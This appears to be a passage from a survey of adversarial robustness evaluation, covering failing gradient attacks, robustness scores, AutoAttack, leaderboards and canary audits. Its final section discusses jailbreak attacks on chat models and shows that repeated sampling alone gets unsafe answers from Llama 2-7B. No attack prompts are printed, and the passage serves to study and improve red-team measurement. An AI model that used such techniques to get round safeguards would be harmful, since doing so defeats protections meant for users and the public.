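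FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged. With a budget of 0.08, PGD almost always fails because its random starting point rarely lands close enough to the boundary for the gradient to reappear. When both attacks fail, the image appears robust at 0.08, even though an adversarial example exists within that budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack can still find the boundary because it uses class scores instead of probabilities.

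Defensive distillation has a similar effect in real networks. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked 100 images on a distilled network. Accuracy was 95% under the attack from the original evaluation and 99% under a version of APGD, so at least 94 images withstood both. Both attacks relied on probabilities. When the researchers switched the original attack to class scores, accuracy fell to 1%. Kappa for the two failing attacks could not exceed 0.32, but only because they succeeded so rarely.

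Pintor and colleagues list six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail, with a warning sign and a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Approximate the gradient of that part |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss varies by at least 10% among points very close to the image | Average over many random changes |
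| The code returns the last image it tried | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one does not | Keep the best image found |
| The search stops too soon | The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the complete model |
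| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The third failure affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries. The last sign is especially clear, because an attack that can change the image without limit could turn it into a picture of another class, so an adversarial perturbation must exist.

The original evaluations of seven published defences reported robust accuracies between 32% and 95% on the tested images. After the remedies, no defence exceeded 9%. The signs did not appear for an ordinary network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

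Disagreement between attacks can also show that one of them failed. On one of the seven defences, two versions of APGD with different losses left accuracies of 3% and 68%, so one version must have failed on at least 65 images that the other broke. On the distilled network, a version of APGD that used class scores broke all 100 images. The leaderboard RobustBench similarly flags a model if the gradient-free Square attack breaks more images than the gradient-based attacks do. This check can miss failures because searching without gradients is harder.

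Pintor and colleagues warn that finding none of the six signs does not prove robustness, just as passing software tests does not prove that a program has no bugs. The signs are still useful for checking each image in a ranking. If an attack on an image shows one of them, a researcher should repair the attack or record the distance as unknown. Assigning the maximum distance would rank the image among the most robust because the attack was faulty.

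### What the score counts

Perfectly accurate scores can still disagree if they measure different things. In a simple example, three images have only two pixel values each, and an attack can change each image by an L2 distance of at most 1. The model misclassifies image A if the first value rises by at least 0.5. It misclassifies image B if the perturbation is at least 0.5 in size and points within 6 degrees of the direction that raises only the first value. It misclassifies image C if the first value rises by at least 0.9.

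| Image | Broken with a budget of 1 | Adversarial distance | Share of full-budget perturbations that succeed | Average angle from a random direction to the nearest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.5 | 33% | 40° |
| B | Yes | 0.5 | 3% | 84° |
| C | Yes | 0.9 | 14% | 66° |

Success at a single budget doesn't distinguish the three images. Distance is the same for A and B and larger for C, although ten times as many perturbations succeed on A as on B. B is more fragile than C by distance but more robust by the share of perturbations that succeed. A count of attack steps, like the one Stock and Cisse used to choose prototypes, also depends on the step size. With steps of 0.3 straight towards the boundary, any distance above 0.3 and up to 0.6 takes two steps.

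The last column is the idea behind adversarial sparsity, a score that Olivier and Raj (2022) proposed in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* Successful perturbations of a real image are so rare that random sampling would almost never find one, which makes their share hard to estimate directly. Olivier and Raj instead pick a random direction, find the smallest angle around it within which PGD succeeds, and average that angle over 100 directions. For L-infinity, they start from a random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by ε, then count how many randomly chosen values PGD must be free to change before it succeeds.

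With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the average count was 57 of the 3,072 pixel values for an undefended ResNet-18 and 277 for an adversarially trained one. The count can also reveal partial protection. Compressing images with JPEG before classifying them raised it from 57 to 81, although strong attacks still succeeded on every image.

The score can be misleading when successful perturbations are bunched together. Suppose a perturbation succeeds exactly when it brightens one particular pixel value. Half of the starting patterns already succeed, so PGD needs to change no values. For the other half, PGD must be allowed to change about 1,536 values on average before that one is included. The overall score is about 768, nearly three times the average for the adversarially trained network, even though half of all full-budget perturbations succeed. Olivier and Raj acknowledge this kind of case,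 and when they compare models they assume that the successful regions have similar widths.

Sparsity is also hard to compare between networks because it is averaged only over images that have an adversarial example within the budget. For L-infinity perturbations, networks with higher robust accuracy often had lower sparsity. One network with 66% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 202, while another with 47% had 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training protects the images that only a few perturbations could break, which leaves the more vulnerable images in the average.

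Distance matters most when an attacker can search freely, because one successful perturbation is enough. If the attacker has little control over the perturbation, its direction may be close to random, and the share of perturbations that succeed, which sparsity measures, becomes more relevant. Failed searches can affect both measures, because sparsity also relies on PGD.

### When a large distance is a fault

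A classifier that gives every image the same label has an infinite adversarial distance for every input, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They also describe a more realistic MNIST classifier that first turns each pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so even a large L-infinity perturbation usually has no effect. But two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step, so the classifier must give them the same label.

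This fault is called excessive invariance, meaning that the model's prediction stays the same when the true class has changed. An adversarial distance of 0.35 is a good result for an image if the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see has a size of 0.5. If that perturbation has a size of 0.2, the same distance means that the model's prediction doesn't change when it should.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such perturbations on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like it while staying within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful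 if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity budget | Class changed, by program | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One tested network came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test images, no L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4 could produce a wrong answer. On the program's 100 examples at that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that each image's original label remains the right answer for every perturbation within the budget. A certified lower bound therefore rules out the possibility that an attack missed a smaller perturbation that changes the network's answer, but the network may still be excessively invariant, keeping its answer when the right one has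 changed.

Adversarial training made the problem worse. When people saw a new digit in one of the program's examples at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave that digit 33% of the time, but a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. Even training with budgets below 0.1 worsened the problem. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST contains few images between one digit and another, so a network can learn patterns that are robust and predictive within the dataset but do not define the digit, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, though networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

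It would be hard to fix this by choosing a better norm. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, since a new image could take the label of its nearest neighbour. People therefore have to judge how far each image can change before its class does.

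A single limit may not suit every image either, because Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to confuse than others. Their L-infinity attack always turned 1s into 7s or 4s. Some of the small adversarial distances for MNIST's 1s may therefore be correct.

The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful when the altered image no longer fits its original label, so the network was right to change its answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their best CIFAR-10 network, which kept 74% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. From a small study with people, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Some images that appeared fragile may therefore have had no true adversarial example within the budget.

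This mistake is probably most common on robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people are more easily fooled by adversarial images made against such networks. Anyone who ranks images by distance on a robust network should look at the perturbed images, at least those near the budget, to check that the original label still fits.

### Cheap substitutes for distance

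Measuring distances takes so much computation that researchers often use the network's own output instead, usually its confidence or the gap between its two highest class scores. These two measures can rank images differently. With a gap of 2, for example, the network's confidence is 88% if only one other class has a non-negligible score, but 45% if nine other classes tie for second.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by score gap gives the same order as ranking them by adversarial distance. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, at every budget, some cut-off on the gap separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones. If the two rankings order a pair of inputs differently, then at any budget between their distances, the input with the smaller distance is fragile and the other is robust. The fragile input has the larger gap,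 so no cut-off classifies both correctly.

No real network meets this condition perfectly, but 30 of the 32 networks came close enough for the gap to be useful. The researchers set each network's cut-off to catch 95% of the images that an attack could break at 8/255. On those 30 networks, the cut-off also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. On the other two, it flagged about 83%, but using the network's internal encoding to predict distance reduced these false alarms to 51% and 33%.

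A network's overall robustness does not show whether the substitute will work. One of the exceptions had a robust accuracy of 64%, the third highest of all the networks tested. The norm can also matter. The training method behind the worse exception produced a network with a Kendall's tau of 0.28 when used for L-infinity, but 0.66 when used for L2. Tau ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2, and from 0.63 to 0.78 across five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images.

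Differences between classes do not seem to explain the success. Ngnawé and colleagues found that, for one network with a high tau, the correlation stayed strong within each class. For a network with a low tau, it varied widely between classes.

Score gaps cannot be compared across networks. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off that matched a budget of 8/255 ranged from 1.2 on one network to 11.0 on another. Each network therefore needs its own calibration against measured distances, which come from an attack. If the attack fails on some images, the calibration will also be wrong.

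The tests also covered only adversarially trained networks, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that distances mean much on networks where every image is close to the boundary. They warn that very long training can pull a network's internal encodings of each class towards a single point, which could erase the differences that the gap relies on. They studied ordinary test images, but an attacker might be able to construct an image with a large gap that is still close to the boundary.

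A newer medical study, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adds little evidence on these points. It used the idea to train networks that classify lung tumours from 143 microscope slides, and reports a Kendall's tau of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data. This tau compares class scores with the network's internal features, which the last layer already links, so it does not show whether the gap between class scores predicts the smallest change to the image itself. Still, the drop on validation data is a reason to check any such correlation on images the network has not trained on.

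The score gap may be most useful for deciding where to use more computation. Calculating it takes only one pass through the network, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using it to select the images that most need a thorough attack or formal verification.

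## How does overlap affect the robustness figure reported for a model?

Researchers usually summarise a model's robustness in one number, its robust accuracy, which counts only the inputs that every attack fails to break. A second attack therefore lowers this number only by breaking inputs that the first attack did not.

In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, attack A breaks 900 and attack B breaks 800, but B adds 40 to A's total, so robust accuracy is 6%. The model's accuracy is 10% under A alone and 20% under B alone, which averages to 15%. That average would be 15% regardless of the overlap, while robust accuracy could range from 0% to 10%. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the researcher includes. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 43% and leave robust accuracy at 6%.

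In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to take the worst attack for each input:

robust accuracy = mean over inputs of (minimum over attacks of correct)

where "correct" is 1 if the model classifies the attacked input correctly and 0 if it does not. Swapping the mean and the minimum gives the accuracy under the single strongest attack, which is 10% in the example. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice this second figure is often very close to the first. That is a claim about overlap, because it holds only if the strongest attack breaks nearly everything that the others break.

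Taking the worst attack for each input also settles the comparison in the common case where one model does better under attack X and another under attack Y. Each model gets a single figure, and the figures are comparable as long as the norm and budget are the same.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues (2019) used their DEEPSEC platform to compare many attacks and defences, and judged the defences by their average results. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that security depends on the most effective attack. On CIFAR-10, a defence labelled NAT had the highest "average security" in DEEPSEC, although earlier attacks had reduced its accuracy below that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training in every norm.

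The average also mixed norms, and it doesn't correspond to how any real attacker would behave. By Carlini's reading, a score of 60% means that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick L-infinity half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time, then pick one of DEEPSEC's attacks in that norm at random.

Replacing the average with the worst case would not have fixed DEEPSEC's results, because DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, which tests transfer. Its comparisons between attacks were also misleading, because it replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, and the number of these differed between attacks. Against one defence, a simple attack called LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 examples, while its stronger, iterative version, ILLC, succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000. LLC had the higher success rate but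 fooled the defended model on about 52 images, compared with 163 for ILLC.

Some of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% with the same model. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the published differences between attacks are not statistically significant.

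The DEEPSEC team responded in the project's GitHub thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019). They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that in practice it is often relative. They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is absolutely secure. They also pointed out that the defence of Mądry and colleagues is strong only within its perturbation budget. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy already allows relative comparisons, since at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, that defence keeps about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend keeps 9%.

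Carlini's argument is stronger. An average over attacks would be the right measure if attackers chose among them in known proportions, but the proportions in DEEPSEC's average reflect only which attacks it implemented.

Their reply in a second thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), raises a more serious difficulty. They said the paper had stated its assumption that the attacker does not know about the defence. Testing against an attacker who does know requires adaptive attacks, which are designed for one specific defence. The result then depends on the evaluator's skill, and nobody can prove that an adaptive attack is the best possible. Carlini answered that security researchers have always required adaptive attacks, and that a study of transfer should be presented as one throughout. Still, a worst-case figure over a chosen set of attacks depends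 on how good those attacks are.

### How AutoAttack combines its attacks

AutoAttack fixes the set of attacks in advance, so the choice depends less on the evaluator's skill. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence, and counts an image as broken if at least one succeeds (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

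The first two are versions of APGD, which starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress slows. At set checkpoints, it checks whether at least 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem:

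loss = −(correct class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up a model's scores is not enough to mask its gradients against this attack. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

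The third attack, FAB, also targets nine classes in turn. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each of four attacks alone and under all four together. The networks come from Mądry and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255, or 0.031 for the last network, and the final column is calculated from the others.

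| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four combined | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 46.7% |
| Carmon | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 48.8% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.3% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 43.0% |

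A single attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Pang and colleagues' network classifies 93.52% of unmodified images correctly and seems to lose only four percentage points under APGD with cross-entropy, but two of the other attacks succeed on every image. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB does not succeed on any image.

The averages have the same problem as DEEPSEC's ranking. Wang and Zhang's network is slightly more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues by average accuracy, but 17 points worse by robust accuracy.

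### How much the combination adds

Croce and Hein combine different attacks because some attacks fail badly on some networks, and because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Their results suggest that the first reason matters much more. On 41 of the 46 networks in their main comparison, accuracy under the combined attacks is within one point of accuracy under the best single attack, and the largest gap is 2.2 points. This supports Carlini and colleagues' remark that the strongest attack usually comes close to the worst case for each input.

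The strongest attack is hard to predict. APGD with the new loss was most often the best on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but Square was the best on MNIST. Across all networks, APGD with the new loss left accuracy at most 12 points higher than the best attack did, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

These totals also provide some of the best evidence on overlap, because each attack ran alone on all 10,000 test images. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square broke 3,404 images that the network had classified correctly. APGD with the new loss missed at most 24 of these, because the other three attacks together added only 24 images to its total. APGD therefore also broke at least 99% of them, compared with the 49% expected by chance. Kappa is at least 0.78, close to the maximum of 0.80 that the two success rates allow. Shared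 gradient errors cannot explain this agreement, since Square uses no gradients.

Agreement between attacks is high even where combining them helps most. On Wang and Zhang's network, the kappa between FAB and APGD with the new loss must be at least 0.87. But APGD with cross-entropy missed about 65% of the images that FAB broke on that network. Attacks that work well on a network tend to break the same images, but any given attack may not work well on it.

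Combining results is harder when the model behaves randomly, because an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next. For such models, Croce and Hein ran each attack five times and used the attack with the higher average success rate for each image. On one randomised defence, this lowered accuracy from 30.1% under the best single attack to 26.3%. Some of that drop could be luck, because if two attacks each have a 50% chance of success on an image, the better of their five-run success rates will be about 62% on average.

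### Choosing which attack to add

The most useful attack to add is the one that breaks the most surviving inputs, which need not be the one with the highest success rate. In the example, attacks A and B break 940 inputs and leave 60. A third attack that breaks 930 inputs adds nothing if all of them are among those 940, while one that breaks only 100 could break all 60 survivors. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues discourage running several nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD.

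*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to search for a combination of AutoAttack's components that achieves a high success rate in few steps.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) considered a much larger set of 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which the researchers built by splitting known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombining them. On seven datasets, they compared each attack with the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attack they defined to bound how well any attack in the set can do. Which attacks did well depended heavily on the type of data, the norm, the amount of computation allowed, and whether the model had robust training. A fixed set of four attacks that works well on image classifiers may therefore be a poor choice for other kinds of data.

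### What leaderboards report

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, to keep developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack's four attacks. The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy on unmodified images, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. Another column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable.

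As of April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity perturbations, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse adds an operation to this network and raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the gradient of the added operation with a usable approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The warning column had not flagged the MeanSparse network. MeanSparse also has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, 44.78%, but ranks second by best-known accuracy, with 42.25%.

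Of the 99 networks on the CIFAR-10 list, only four have a best-known accuracy more than half a point below their AutoAttack result. One network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after a transfer attack from a related network. The accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because evaluators restarted the Square attack 30 times, so many of its apparently robust images had survived only because the search was too short. AutoAttack could be further off for the other 95 networks than the list shows, because nobody may have submitted a stronger attack for many of them.

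### What one percentage leaves out

Two networks with the same robust accuracy can fail on different inputs. The CIFAR-10 list has two networks with a best-known robust accuracy of 64.20%. They could be robust on the same 6,420 test images or share as few as 2,840. The figure also doesn't show how failures are spread across classes. A robust accuracy of 60% could mean 60% in every class, or 100% in six classes and 0% in the other four.

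Overlap between networks' failures also affects how reliable a ranking is. The top two networks on the CIFAR-10 list differ by 0.61 points. If they gave different results on 9% of the 10,000 images, the standard error of that difference would be 0.3 points, so the lead would be about two standard errors. If their failures were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Publishing the result for each image would let readers calculate the standard error. It would also reduce the sampling problem that arises when researchers test on different random subsets, as Ozbulak and colleagues did.

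Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how fragile the broken inputs are. Suppose two models each keep 50% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The first may lose the other half of its inputs at 7/255, and the second may lose them at 1/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. This curve would distinguish the two models, but it wouldn't show which inputs are fragile.

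### Planting inputs in the training set

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) propose testing a defence on inputs chosen to be fragile. They borrow the idea from audits of private training, in which testers add special examples called canaries to the training data to see how much the model reveals about them.

They first train a reference network with the defence and estimate how close each training image is to the boundary:

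score = margin − ε · ‖gradient of the margin‖₁

The score is the linear approximation from earlier, which estimates how much of the margin would remain after the worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε. Jung and Szyller select the 1% of images with the lowest scores (500 images on CIFAR-10). They leave the images unchanged but replace each label with the reference network's second-ranked class, then train a new network on the altered dataset.

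The test uses only canaries to which the new network gives the planted label. For each one, 20-step PGD searches for a perturbation within 8/255 that restores the original, correct label. The table compares the share of canaries recovered this way with the ordinary attack success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that PGD makes the network misclassify. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

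| Defence | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries given the planted label | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three defences have similar robust accuracy but very different recovery rates. Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes weaknesses that standard evaluation misses. They also tested two defences with certified lower bounds. For one, randomised smoothing, the average certified L2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance, so the audit did not contradict any guarantee.

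The 36.8% and 91.1% rates measure different things, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. Recovery does the reverse, so a network that resists it keeps giving the wrong answer. TRADES has the lowest recovery rate, but it also learned nearly all the wrong labels. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller repeated each canary ten times in the training data instead of once. The share of canaries given the planted label rose from 25% to 60%, and the recovery rate fell from 66% to 36%. A defence could therefore score better on this audit by memorising wrong labels more firmly.

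A control group raises a similar doubt. For each canary, the researchers chose an ordinary training image of the same class with a similar score and kept its original label. The network still misclassified 119 of these 500 images as the reference network's second choice. PGD restored the correct label on 118 of the 119, with smaller perturbations on average than the canaries needed. Jung and Szyller acknowledge that such fragile images already exist in the data and that planting labels mainly makes the failures more common. Much of the high recovery rate therefore comes from choosing images near the boundary.

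The control experiments also show that networks agree less about the most fragile images than about images in general. Jung and Szyller trained three reference networks that differed only in their random starting point. Any two of them ranked the images similarly, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.88, but shared only 125 to 134 of their 500 canaries. Random selection would give an overlap of about 5, and normally distributed scores with that correlation would give roughly half of the 500. The recovery rate stayed between 89% and 90%, so the audit seems to measure a tendency of the training method more reliably than it identifies particular fragile images.

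For these three defences, the audit relies on 20-step PGD alone, so a low recovery rate could mean that the search failed. The audit also requires training a new network, and usually a reference network too, so it cannot test a finished model directly. With the method of Mądry and colleagues, the network trained with canaries classified 81.2% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the network trained without them. A simpler way to describe a finished model's most fragile inputs would be to report low percentiles of the adversarial distance, such as the distance below which the most fragile 5% of correctly classified test images fall.

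## Do different attacks on language models succeed on the same requests?

Overlap between attacks is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers can measure the size of a change to an image with a norm, but text has no agreed equivalent, since replacing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. Chat models add to the difficulty because they can give different answers to the same prompt, and someone has to decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack.

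### Text classifiers

Raina and Gales extended their image study to text in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked classifiers built on the language models BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and Electra, using movie reviews labelled positive or negative and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Each attack rewords the text under its own rules about acceptable changes. An input's distance is the smallest estimated change in meaning among the acceptable rewordings that change the classifier's answer.

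Spearman's rho between the attacks TextFooler and BAE was only 0.03 to 0.17 across three models and both datasets, far below the values for image classifiers. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different rules, since one attack may allow a rewording that the other forbids. The two attacks also measure changes in meaning differently, so the low correlation may reflect how they define distance more than disagreement about which sentences are fragile.

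At their default settings, the attacks fail on the same reviews more often than they would by chance. On BERT, four attacks individually changed the answer on 64% to 81% of the correctly classified movie reviews, and at least one succeeded on 96.1%. The other 3.9% survived all four, whereas independent attacks with the same success rates would have left only 0.3%. On the other three models, 1.9% to 2.7% survived, compared with 0.3% to 0.7% expected by chance. Raina and Gales take such high combined success rates as evidence that the attacks succeed on different samples, but independent attacks would have produced even higher ones. The results are still much closer to independence than to complete overlap, which would have left 15% to 24% of reviews unbroken.

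Fragility carried over between models better than between attacks. A detector trained on TextFooler distances for the other three models had an F1 score of 0.46 at finding movie reviews attackable for Electra, compared with 0.24 for confidence. When Raina and Gales switched to BAE and looked for reviews attackable for all four models, the detector and both confidence methods scored 0.555. The identical scores suggest that each method did best by flagging every review. Under BAE, the detector was still somewhat better than confidence at finding robust movie reviews (0.25 compared with 0.13), but not robust tweets.

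### Success over several attempts

For a chat model, the source input is a request that the model should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. An attempt is one try at obtaining an answer, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the answer counts as a success. The attack success rate over K attempts, or ASR@K, is the share of requests for which the judge accepts at least one of K answers. If the attempts are independent and request i has a success chance of pᵢ each time, then

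ASR@K = average over requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

K works somewhat like a perturbation budget, because a larger K lets the attack succeed on more requests. How quickly ASR@K grows depends on how much the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. For example, if a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average, 90 attempts give an ASR of about 60% when every request has that same chance, but about 42% when half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none.

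Overlap also arises when some requests are harder than others. Suppose an evaluator makes two separate runs of 90 attempts per request. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the runs agree only by chance, and kappa is 0. If half the requests are impossible and the rest have a 2% chance, kappa is 0.72, because neither run can succeed on the impossible half. With only one attempt per run, kappa for these unequal requests would be 0.01. Low overlap after a few attempts is therefore weak evidence that two attacks work on different requests.

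### When success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity means they estimate those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the second drew only one. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success. To test repeated sampling without an attack, they also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published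 attacks had scored 88% on this model, though with a different judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in this benchmark and found that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model may answer such requests without any attack, so they inflate overlap just as misclassified images do, and researchers should leave them out when measuring agreement.

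Judges can distort comparisons even when their overall accuracy is the same for every model. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One model appears to have a rate of 60% and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers.

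### How the judge changes the ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested this problem in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), using eight attacks, three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) and 50 requests. They compared three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, scores whether an answer is specific and convincing. The table gives the average success rates for four of the attacks and for unmodified requests.

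| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack using low-resource languages ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't fulfill the request either.

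The choice of judge can also reverse a conclusion about overlap. Of the 150 combinations of request and model, the low-resource-language attack and persuasive prompts must both succeed on at least 87 when keyword matching is the judge, but can both succeed on at most four when Qwen3-30B is the judge.

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed another ranking, this time with the same judge. In the original setup on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When both attacks were limited to five candidate answers per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

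Automated judges can err in either direction when compared with human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the successes, but it also labelled enough failures as successes that its total was about 17% higher than the human count. Three general chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 human-verified answers, found that standard automated judges greatly overstate attack success.

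### Asking the same question 100 times

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, at their software's default randomness setting. With one answer per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. In an informal manual review, it was about 42%.

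A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing. But repetition gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepted 0.7% of failed answers, independently each time, would report a success for half the requests after 100 answers to each, even if none had succeeded. The manual estimate of 42% suggests that most of the successes under Qwen3-30B were real, although the reviewer had no formal criteria.

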